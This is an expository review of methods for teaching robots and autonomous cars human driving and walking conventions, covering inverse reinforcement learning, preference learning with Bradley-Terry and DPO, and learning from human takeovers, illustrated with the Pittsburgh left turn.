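where η is a small step size. If the model takes more left turns than the drivers did, the update makes left turns more costly. It stops changing the weights when the features match. On a road map, where each action has a known result, the log-probability has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on. Software can also add up the contributions of all routes segment by segment, without listing every route.

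### What one choice of route reveals

Suppose drivers can choose between two routes. One takes 10 minutes and includes a left turn across oncoming traffic. The other takes 11 minutes without the turn, and 80% of drivers take it. If a minute costs 1 unit and the turn costs c units, the rewards are −(10 + c) and −11. The second route is four times as popular as the first, so

4 = exp(−11 + 10 + c) = exp(c − 1),

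which gives c = 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4 minutes. One minute of this offsets the longer drive, and the other 1.4 minutes account for the size of the majority.

The update raises the cost of the turn in steps. At a cost of zero, the model predicts that 73% of drivers will take the turn, compared with 20% in the data. With η = 1, the first step raises the cost to 0.53, and the predicted share falls to 62%. The cost keeps rising until the predicted share reaches 20%.

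However, the figure of 1 unit per minute was an assumption. If a minute counts for a units, then 4 = exp(c − a), and the turn is equivalent to 1 + (ln 4)/a minutes. Here a measures how strongly drivers respond to a minute's difference. The more weakly they respond, the larger the difference between the routes must be to produce an 80–20 split.

| Cost of a minute, a | Worth of the turn | Predicted share avoiding the turn if that takes 3 extra minutes |
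|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 3.8 minutes | 60% |
| 1 unit | 2.4 minutes | 35% |
| 2 units | 1.7 minutes | 7% |

All three rows fit the observed choice perfectly, but they give very different predictions for a detour that nobody has demonstrated. Observing more drivers choose between the same two routes would not help distinguish them, because the turn always comes with a one-minute saving.

Drivers' choices between a different pair of routes would show how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid the turn. Suppose two other routes have no difficult turns and take 10 and 12 minutes. If 88% of drivers take the shorter one, then exp(2a) = 0.88/0.12, so a is about 1 and avoiding the turn is worth 2.4 minutes to them. If only 73% take it, a is about 0.5 and avoiding the turn is worth 3.8 minutes.

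### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The same difficulty affects inverse reinforcement learning in general. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why several rewards can fit the same behaviour when the method assumes that people always choose the best action. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anything people do. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Two rewards that really are different may still make the same behaviour best in the situations observed.

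The maximum-entropy form deals with the first two problems. A constant reward would predict an even split between the routes, so an 80–20 split rules it out. The scale of the reward now affects how consistently people choose. The third problem remains, as the table shows.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that if people's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a model that matches the demonstrators on those features earns as much reward as they did, whatever the true weights are. Not knowing the weights is therefore harmless if the machine will face only the choices that the demonstrators faced, but it becomes a problem when the machine has to act somewhere else.

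Varied data is the best remedy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that watching a person do a single task can never identify the reward. It also shows that if two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible environment, whatever known reward the task adds, they can differ only by a constant, which has no practical effect. No project can observe every environment, but engineers can look for situations in which the rewards that still fit the data would lead to different behaviour.

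At the Pittsburgh junction, an oncoming driver who waits when the light turns green may want to save the turning driver time, or may fear hitting a car that is about to go anyway. If every turning car in the recordings is already creeping forward, a reward function based on either motive predicts that the oncoming driver will wait. Recordings in which the turning car sits still would help tell the motives apart, because a courteous driver would still wait, while one who only feared a collision would go.

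Engineers can also narrow the choice with assumptions. They might take the value of a minute from a separate study, or limit the features to a few that they think matter. Another common step is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights so that the model does not rely entirely on rare, highly specific features. This always produces an answer, but where the data cannot separate two features, the split of weight between them depends on the penalty.

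### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how drivers choose routes. They gave GPS loggers to 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. In about three months, the loggers recorded over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model's features described each segment's road type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns between segments.

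The two 2008 papers divided the trips differently, so their results are not directly comparable. The second also added time of day and traffic reports.

| Prediction | Share of trips used for training | Learned reward | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route, by share of distance matched | 20% | 78.8% | 72.4% (fastest route) |
| Route, by share of distance matched | 80% | 82.6% | 72.5% (fastest route) |
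| Next turn, with the destination known | 80% | 93.2% | 86.2% (Markov model) |

The Markov model in the last row predicts a turn from what drivers did before in matching circumstances, so it copies actions without modelling reasons. Ziebart and colleagues also tried a version that took account of the destination. Its accuracy was 85.8% when it treated the whole map as one destination, and fell to 59.3% when it divided the map into four million cells, because that left too few past examples for each combination of junction and destination. The learned reward avoids this problem because a mile of interstate has the same features wherever the driver is going. Even without traffic reports and time of day, it predicted 91.0% of turns correctly.

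The study shows that a modest number of experienced people can teach a machine route preferences that apply across a whole city. But its data can't show how a driver deals with an oncoming car at a green light, because the loggers recorded a position only every 6 to 10 seconds.

### Routes for the whole world

Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to a Google Maps road network with about 200 million states, training on 110 million trips. They split the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. Their baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

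For driving, the learned reward raised the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as scooters, the relative gain was 24.1%. The new algorithm was only 0.4% more accurate than the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method for driving and 0.2% more accurate for two-wheelers, so most of the improvement came from learning a reward at all.

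Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a reward suits route planning better than a policy because the reward for each road stays the same when the destination changes. Google can therefore calculate the rewards once, store them, and use an ordinary search program to find the best route for each request. A policy would need to learn what to do at every junction for every destination.

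The learned rewards also reflect local knowledge. In Nottingham, Google's system had marked a road as private because it has a large gate, and sent drivers on a long detour. Local drivers regularly used the road because the gate is almost never closed, and the learned reward favoured it. Accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues tested each region's reward in other regions, and they attribute the drop to local preferences.

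Some of this knowledge applies only to one place. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, a neural network that scored roads by their general properties matched 46.3% of driving trips exactly, up from 42.7% for the hand-tuned baseline. Adding an individual reward for every road segment raised this to 50.3%. Roughly half the gain over the baseline therefore came from facts about particular roads, like the Nottingham gate, that are no use in another city.

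The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so its directions probably influenced some of their choices. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that noisy or poor routes will have taught the system some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

### Robots among pedestrians

People walking through a crowd follow its flow, keep to one side and make room for one another, mostly without thinking. Henry, Vollmer and colleagues extended the maximum-entropy method to a robot that can see only the people near it in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010). The features were distance, crowd density, and the speed and direction of nearby people relative to the robot. Because pedestrians' knowledge changes as they walk, the researchers explained each stretch of a path by what the person could have observed at that point.

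The robot learned to favor moving with the flow of the crowd over moving against it. With no crowd, it took the shortest path. Over six runs, its path was on average 0.9 units from the one a simulated pedestrian took, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path. Both the training and the tests used a crowd simulator, so the results show that the method can recover the preferences built into the simulator, which may differ from those of real pedestrians.

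For *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues recorded four people walking around a room for an hour. To distract the walkers from navigating, the researchers had them read and memorise newspaper articles posted at different spots. This is a neat way to record a tacit skill, because people who are thinking about how they walk may walk differently.

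The model assigns a joint probability to the paths of everyone in an encounter, including the robot. It treats passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options, so it doesn't average them into a path that leads to a collision. Ten judges watched animations of real and computed paths. They judged 68% of the model's paths to be human, compared with 79% of the real ones and 35% of those from an older model that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed and pulled them.

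Predicting everyone's paths together lets a robot count on people to cooperate. Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on a robotic wheelchair. In one trial, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. A planner that treated them as fixed obstacles would have found no way through. The wheelchair predicted that they would move aside when it did, and all three passed. In another trial, a pedestrian kept to the side the wheelchair had planned to use, so the wheelchair changed its plan.

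The researchers also compared the model, in ten simulated encounters, with a conventional planner that assumed people keep walking at a constant velocity. With a safety margin of 0.8 metres, the planner had to stop in 60% of time steps. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it rarely stopped but came within 0.16 metres of people on average. The learned model never had to stop and kept an average minimum distance of 0.34 metres. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed recordings of people avoiding a third person, so they could not react to the robot's clumsy movements or take advantage of it when it gave way.

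Newer work represents crowds in more detail. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) learns from demonstrations using a network of who is interacting with whom, including interactions between pedestrians. Other recent systems adapt to social rules without inferring them from people. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) adapts a trained diffusion policy to keep to whichever side the designers specify, left or right, without changing the original policy.

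*RANGER* (2026) trains a robot that navigates by camera. In one narrow corridor, it reached its goal while staying at least 0.53 metres from pedestrians. Its designers wrote the objective for each social skill by hand and left discovering norms from human behaviour to future work. The simulated pedestrians do not fully respond to the robot, so the robot gets limited practice at mutual yielding. Some designers avoid learned policies altogether. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) argues that the behaviour of such policies is hard to predict or guarantee.

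### Courtesy as a single number

Drivers differ in how much they care about other people's convenience. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this with *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology. It is an angle φ that sets the balance between a driver's own reward and the other driver's:

utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward).

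An egoist has an angle of 0° and considers only their own reward. A "prosocial" driver, at 45°, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruist, at 90°, considers only the other person's reward. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other's loss.

The payoffs for the Pittsburgh left in the first section show how this works. If the turning driver goes first, the oncoming driver gets 2 and the turning driver gets 3. If the oncoming driver goes first, they get 3 and 1 respectively. The oncoming driver prefers to yield when

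2 cos φ + 3 sin φ > 3 cos φ + sin φ,

which means that tan φ must exceed 1/2, or φ must exceed about 27°. A prosocial driver would therefore choose to yield and an egoist would choose to go first.

An automated car cannot ask an oncoming driver for their angle, so it estimates it. The car uses rewards learned from human driving to predict a path for each of several possible angles, and favours the angle whose path best fits what the driver has done so far. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 motorway merges recorded in the United States. They scored each method by its squared error in predicting positions, relative to a baseline that ignored interaction between drivers:

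| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each driver modelled alone | 1.000 |
| Interacting drivers, all egoists | 0.947 |
| Interacting drivers, best fixed angles | 0.821 |
| Interacting drivers, angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline gain of 25% compares the last row with the first. Estimating the angles reduced the error by about 20% compared with a model in which drivers interact but consider only their own interests. That is a substantial improvement from adding one number per driver, although all the merges came from one highway.

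A single score for a driver's generosity cannot show whether the driver yields out of courtesy or because of a local convention. By the calculation in the first section, even a selfish driver at the Pittsburgh junction should wait if the chance that the other car will turn is above about 3%. Selfish drivers will therefore yield too where people expect the Pittsburgh left, and an autonomous car that doesn't account for the convention may score them as generous. If the car relied on those scores in a city without the custom, it could turn in front of someone who had no intention of stopping.

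*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) also notes that some benefits, such as avoiding a collision, belong to both drivers, so it is unclear how to divide them between "own" and "other's".

### People who do not maximise

Inverse reinforcement learning does not require drivers to calculate a reward before turning the wheel, and few do. Henry and colleagues assume that people choose paths as if minimising a cost, even if they do not do so consciously. A tacit skill could well fit that description.

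A more serious problem is that people depart from the best choice in ways the model gets wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that the standard models of choice, including maximum-entropy ones, are much simpler than the real relationship between what people want and what they do. The inferred rewards may therefore be wrong.

In the route example, suppose that 20% of drivers take the left turn out of habit, without comparing routes. The other 80% always choose the route they think is better, and would drive up to 6 extra minutes to avoid the turn. The split is again 80–20. With each minute weighted at 1 unit, the maximum-entropy model estimates that avoiding the turn is worth 2.4 minutes, and predicts that 35% of drivers will accept a 3-minute detour, when 80% actually would.

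*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of such errors. Engineers should therefore test a learned reward on choices unlike those in the training data, such as longer detours, where errors in the model of the drivers are more likely to show.

Imperfect choices can also be informative. If every driver always took the better route, all of them would avoid the turn, and an observer would learn only that they dislike it more than an extra minute of driving. Because 20% do take it, the observer can estimate more precisely how much drivers dislike it, provided that the model describes their behaviour correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes the general point that irrationality can make it easier to infer a person's reward, if the robot models that irrationality accurately.

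Google's results suggest that a more realistic model of people can help in practice. The best version of the algorithm modeled drivers as weighing many alternatives over the next ten steps and following the best route after that. It was more accurate than the standard maximum-entropy model, which includes every alternative all the way to the destination, and it trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in this mixed way, though they have not tested that directly.

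The apparent mistakes may have good reasons behind them. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) assume that drivers choose deliberately and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. On their account, some drivers who take the left turn may have a good reason, such as a passenger waiting on that street. They show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of their approach.

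## Learning from people's comparisons

A driver's recorded choices cover only the situations that traffic happened to produce. Preference learning is attractive mainly because engineers choose which two clips a person compares.

### Judging without performing

People can often judge behaviour that they cannot perform or describe. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. The movement was hard to demonstrate because the robot's body was unlike a person's, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip. But anyone who watches two attempts can say which looks more like a backflip.

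In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about driving. People find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to give one a numerical score. Comparing two clips is easier than scoring them because people don't have to keep to a consistent scale from one clip to the next. They can also judge a manoeuvre without the time pressure of performing it. A Pittsburgh resident who has never driven may still notice, after years as a passenger, that a car turned a moment too late.

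The judge can only assess what the clip shows. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, which would be too short to show a Pittsburgh left. The clip would have to run from the green light until the turning car had cleared the junction. A view from above might also hide the nod that made the turn safe.

### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into a reward function, most methods use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a reward r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

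P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function. This is the maximum-entropy formula from the previous section with only two trajectories to choose from. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose 100 raters watch two clips of a car at a green light. In clip A the car lets an oncoming driver turn left first, and in clip B it sets off at once. If 75 raters prefer A, then

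exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.75/0.25 = 3,

so the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. With only 100 raters the estimate is rough, and anything from about 0.65 to 1.55 would be plausible. Only the difference matters, since adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Engineers can also test the model's predictions. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to a third clip C, then A's score exceeds C's by 2 ln 3 = ln 9, so 90% should prefer A to C. If far fewer do, a single score per clip doesn't describe these raters' preferences. They may be judging one pair on courtesy and another on speed.

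A *reward model* extends this to behaviour that nobody has rated. It is usually a neural network that gives a reward to each moment of a clip, and these rewards are added to get the clip's total. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all the comparisons, where r_w is the total reward of the clip the rater chose and r_l is that of the other clip. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of any answer then never falls below 5%, so one mistaken click adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

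### From rewards to behaviour

One way to use the reward model is to train a policy to score well on it. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. People compare pairs of clips of the policy's recent behaviour.
3. The software refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

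Raters took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and saw less than 1% of what the policy did. In one experiment, about an hour of feedback taught a policy to keep pace with other traffic in a driving game. Raters need to keep making comparisons during training because a policy maximising a learned reward will find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly, and new comparisons correct these mistakes.

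Another safeguard is to keep the policy close to a *reference policy*, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models, but the derivation applies to any policy that assigns probabilities to its options. For a given reward, the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference is

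π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the situation, a is the behaviour and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both behaviours start from the same situation, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. The loss for one comparison becomes

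−log σ(β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x))).

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen behaviour relative to the rejected one, and has most effect on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The method is simpler because the policy doesn't have to generate new behaviour during training. Engineers may still want a separate reward model so they can inspect its scores or use them to choose between plans.

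The choice of β strongly affects how often the trained policy follows a local practice. Suppose the reference policy waits for the turning car half of the time, and 75% of raters prefer waiting. With β = 1, the trained policy's odds of waiting are 3 to 1, so it waits 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, so it practically always waits. If the reference policy came from a city without the custom and waited only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to about 3%, and β = 0.1 would raise it to 99.8%. The raters' votes are the same in every case, and they show which behaviour people prefer rather than how often local drivers do it.

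### Choosing what to ask

The answer to a two-way question provides at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. It is therefore worth choosing the questions carefully, which researchers call *active querying*.

In the previous section's route example, suppose engineers know only that avoiding a left turn is worth between 0 and 8 extra minutes to a driver. Asking whether the driver would accept a 4-minute detour halves the range, whatever the answer. Asking about a detour of 7 minutes 50 seconds would probably reveal little. Because people sometimes answer inconsistently, the software lowers the probability of the values an answer contradicts instead of ruling them out.

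Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to driving in 2017. Their software kept a probability distribution over possible reward weights and looked for the question whose answer would eliminate the most of it. It also generated the two trajectories in each question, subject to the physics of the car, instead of picking them from recordings. It found the right reward faster than methods that lacked either feature. Working out each question separately takes time, so Biyik and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, generate questions in batches. They use a probability model that favours varied sets, so that the questions in a batch aren't all about the same thing.

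Recordings from the Pittsburgh junction may never show a turning car that stays still, a case that would help engineers tell whether oncoming drivers wait out of courtesy or fear of a collision. Engineers could create two clips of this case for raters to compare, one in which the oncoming car waits and one in which it goes.

The most informative question may be one that people can't answer reliably. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead picks clips in which a robot arm clearly moves, and moves in different directions, because people should find these easier to compare. Its best version averaged 97% success on six simulated tasks, against 70% for the best rival method. However, a program supplied the labels in those simulations,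 and every pair would have been equally easy for it, so the results can't show that the questions are easier for people.

### Where the labels come from

Many recent studies of preference learning use a scoring rule instead of asking people for their preferences during training. This saves money, but the substitution matters a great deal for local practice because a scoring rule, like any hand-written program, leaves out its author's tacit knowledge.

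*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from rules combined with recorded driving. For each scene, the software sampled 1,024 paths from a policy that chooses among 8,192, then selected two of them as a pair. The preferred path had the best combination of closeness to the human driver's path and a simulator's score for safety, progress and comfort. The rejected path was close to the human driver's but scored badly in the simulator. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the policy's score on the NAVSIM benchmark, which tests four-second plans, from 88.8 to 90.0, compared with 94.8 for human drivers.

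These pairs help because a cloning loss barely penalises a path that strays slightly from the human one, even though that path may hit something. But Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules and the simulator limit what the preferences can capture. The score doesn't account for local custom, and because it rewards progress, a car that let someone turn left ahead of it would tend to lose points.

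Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used rules to label comparisons in *STAGE*. Drivers recorded varied behaviour in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers then used a formula to label which of two recorded actions was more aggressive, based on speed, throttle, distance to the nearest vehicle and position relative to the lane line. From these labels, they used the Bradley-Terry model to place driving on a continuous scale from −1, the most cautious, to 1, the most aggressive. The user sets the desired value with a slider.

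In 20 random simulated scenarios, the resulting policy safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 51.0% for behavioural cloning. Liu and colleagues found that the same value can seem aggressive in one scene and mild in another. This is a serious problem for learning local practice, because turning first when the light turns green may be aggressive in one city and ordinary in another. The researchers note that users could replace the formula with human labels.

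Two other projects rely on what people did instead of what they preferred. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe TrajHF, a method for changing the style of a policy already trained on ordinary driving. They gathered 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving, partly by studying moments when drivers took over from the car (covered in the next section). They used rules to pick out the key moments, and people checked a sample. During training, the policy proposed eight paths for each scene and earned more reward for paths closer to the one the human driver took.

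Li and colleagues used people's pairwise comparisons only to evaluate the result. Five professional annotators compared paths in 199 clips, without knowing which model had produced them. On average, they judged the new policy at least as good as the original at matching the aggressive style in 75% of clips, compared with 65% for a version that simply copied the same data. Both figures probably overstate the improvement, because ties count as successes and the researchers picked clips in which the original policy clearly missed the style.

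*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated scenarios and gave each a questionnaire about their background and habits. A network learned to match each person's answers to their driving, which produced a list of numbers representing that person. The driving policy takes these numbers as input and is rewarded for how closely it reproduces that person's actions. For spoken requests such as "I'm late for work", a language model proposed how to weight safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts reviewed the weights.

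Wang and colleagues report detailed results for four drivers, two of whom were not in the policy's training data. Software sorted the policy's driving into the right driver's style group on 11 of 12 test routes for each familiar driver and 10 of 12 for each new one. With an earlier method, the driving was sorted correctly on only 3 to 7 routes. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the policy's driving was to the real driver's, and their average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

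Another model can also replace the human raters. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, compared pairs of robot videos and chose the better one in each pair. Its choices can supply some common sense. When the researchers judged a hammering robot only by whether the nail went in, it could learn to strike with the hammer's handle. To prevent this, they chose rewards that agreed with the model's preferences. Such a model's training data may well include the Pittsburgh left, which has been in the news. The data is much less likely to include how long a driver at a particular junction hesitates before giving up the right of way, since few people would write that down.

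### Flying by preference

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used human labels to help train a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person watched 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable answers, skipping pairs that were too hard to judge. Labelling and training together took 4 hours 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team also used human preferences alone to teach it a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward function.

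The same person had earlier written a reward function for the loop. It matched their choices in only 60.7% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, when guessing would give 50%. The person knew exactly what the manoeuvre was for but couldn't capture in a formula what made one flight look better than another, which fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent answers, which researchers could measure by asking the person the same questions twice.

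The study's best-known result shows how well its method recovers a known formula, because the labels in that test came from a hand-written reward. Merk and colleagues trained several reward models and took account of how much they disagreed. Their method achieved 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. The evidence about human judgement comes instead from one annotator, who could see the shape of a flight but not how hard the drone was working.

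### When the crowd disagrees

One person's taste may be enough for a drone trick, but a local practice belongs to a group, so the result depends on who makes the comparisons. Suppose 100 Pittsburgh drivers and 100 people from elsewhere compare the two clips of the car at the green light. The locals favour waiting by 80 to 20, and the outsiders favour not waiting by the same margin. In total, 100 people prefer each clip, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same reward, which doesn't reflect the local convention.

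| Locals | Outsiders | Share preferring to wait | Learned difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 180 | 20 | 74% | +1.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 180 | 26% | −1.05 |

In the last row, the model learns the opposite of the local practice. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make the model more confident. An online survey of the general public could easily produce this mix, since few of its participants would live in any one city.

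*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used self-driving cars for its survey because most people understand the trade-offs of driving, so the researchers needed to filter participants very little. A study of local practice would need to filter them carefully for knowledge of that practice. The survey also asked participants how confident they were and why they chose as they did, and similar questions could help distinguish locals from outsiders. Outsiders might explain that the waiting car was holding up traffic, while locals might say that the other driver was expecting to go.

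An even split can also mean that nobody cares. To tell the two cases apart, engineers can show each rater a second, similar pair. If everyone is indifferent, a rater's two answers will match about half the time. In the mixed crowd, they will match at least 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and more often if individual raters are consistent.

The simplest remedy is to group the raters and fit a separate reward for each group. This gives +1.39 for the locals and −1.39 for the outsiders. If engineers don't know who is local, software can group people who answer similarly, but it needs several answers from each person. It also can't identify the local group without outside information, such as where people learned to drive.

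Separate models waste data, because locals and outsiders probably agree about most things, such as hard braking. **Conditioning on place** avoids this by splitting the reward into a shared part and a local part:

r(clip, city) = r_shared(clip) + r_city(clip).

A new city then needs only enough ratings to learn the second part. Drive My Way does something similar for individual drivers, representing each one with a list of numbers, and a similar list could represent a city instead. The label must record where the rater has experience as well as where the clip was filmed, because an outsider can rate a clip of a Pittsburgh junction without knowing local practice.

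Engineers can also **model expertise** by giving each rater i a reliability a_i, so that the chance of preferring A becomes σ(a_i(r_A − r_B)). A rater with a reliability of zero is guessing. Estimating reliability from agreement with the majority is risky. With 20 locals and 180 outsiders, most outsiders would agree with the majority and most locals would not, so the software would treat the people who know the practice as the worst raters. A test with known answers would be a better measure. Raters could watch a recording that stops as the light turns green and predict what the oncoming driver did next. Experienced local drivers should do well, whether or not they approve of the custom.

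### Personal style and local practice

TrajHF, STAGE and Drive My Way aim to match personal style, so that a car drives as its owner would or as its passenger wants. Local practice also depends on people outside the car. A passenger in a hurry may prefer a car that never waits at a green light, but the driver turning left in front of it needs to know what the car will do.

To separate personal style from local practice, researchers could show the same clips to many drivers in each of several cities. Differences between drivers in the same city would mostly reflect style, while a consistent difference between cities would suggest local practice. Researchers could also tell the drivers that a clip comes from a city where nobody waits for turning cars. Those who prefer waiting only because it is the convention should then change their answer.

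None of these three studies does this. Li and colleagues list "regional norms" among the things that copying can miss, but their data distinguish only aggressive from normal driving. A later section discusses Waymo's published driving data, which human raters scored.

The evidence that driving differs by place comes mostly from recordings. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the safety margins of learned policies with those of local drivers, measured by time to collision. A policy moved directly from one driving culture to another had an error of 5.5 seconds, which fell to 1.8 seconds after it adapted using a little local data. In Google's route data, rewards learned in one region predicted less well in others. Both results suggest that there is local practice to learn, but neither came from people's comparisons.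 These studies did not test whether comparisons by local drivers would capture a convention such as the Pittsburgh left.

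## Learning from corrections and takeovers

A supervisor in a moving car has to act at once and can't replay the scene, as someone comparing clips can. But takeovers provide data on mistakes the car actually makes.

If the supervisor brakes to stop a badly judged Pittsburgh left, the takeover shows that the car's action was unacceptable and that braking was better. It also suggests that the car was already going wrong a moment earlier, although it doesn't show when the mistake began. Methods differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

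### Letting the supervisor choose the moment

The original DAgger method, in which an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner gets into, is hard to use in a real car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that the expert's steering either has no effect or, when control switches at random between expert and learner, takes effect only some of the time. Experts feel this as a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, so the training data no longer show how they normally drive.

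In the human-gated version, the car drives until the expert decides to take over. The expert steers the car back to safety without interruption and then returns control. The software records the expert's actions only during these recoveries and adds them to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a second driver watching for real hazards. The car trained by behavioural cloning left the road six times and collided once. The car trained with ordinary DAgger left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated one did neither. The test used only five obstacle arrangements, and the researchers treat it as a reason for further trials.

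The takeovers also helped the researchers identify when the car was likely to fail. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured its "doubt" by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the later takeovers. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations above the threshold.

### Turning one takeover into several preferences

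Human-gated DAgger teaches the car only about the situations in which the person was driving. If the person takes over early, the car never sees the worse situations it was heading for. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with a forecast:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as steering slightly left.
2. Software predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about a second, if it keeps repeating that action. It draws the path on the supervisor's screen.
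3. The supervisor takes over if the path looks unsafe, illegal or simply unlike what they would do.
4. At each step under the supervisor's control, the software predicts where the policy's action would have led. It records that the supervisor's action is better than the policy's, both in the current situation and in the next L predicted ones.

Training then minimises the sum of two losses,

−log π(a_h | s) − log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)),

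each averaged over its own data. Here a_h is the human's action, a_n is the policy's, s is a situation in which the human was driving, and s̃ is a current or predicted situation. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second resembles direct preference optimisation but needs no reference policy.

With L = 4, each step of human driving supplies five preferences. Four of them are guesses, because nobody saw what the person would have done in those situations. At the Pittsburgh junction, braking is still the right response 0.4 seconds into a bad turn, but after two seconds the car may be across the oncoming lane, where braking is the worst response.

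Cai and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the policy can perform than the human. The limit grows with √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist, where ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how far the recorded preferences differ from the human's true preferences, and δ_dist measures how far the situations in the data differ from those the policy encounters. A larger L reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving simulator, L = 4 worked best.

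The next table compares the method with the most successful competing method, Proxy Value Propagation, which also learns from takeovers. "Program" means a trained network acted as the supervisor.

| Simulated task | Supervisor | Supervised steps, new method | Success | Supervised steps, rival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (MetaDrive) | Person | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
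| Driving (MetaDrive) | Program | 1,200 of 6,000 | 80% | 2,500 of 10,000 | 56% |
| Wiping a board (Robosuite) | Program | 200 of 2,000 | 80% | 2,300 of 4,000 | 58% |
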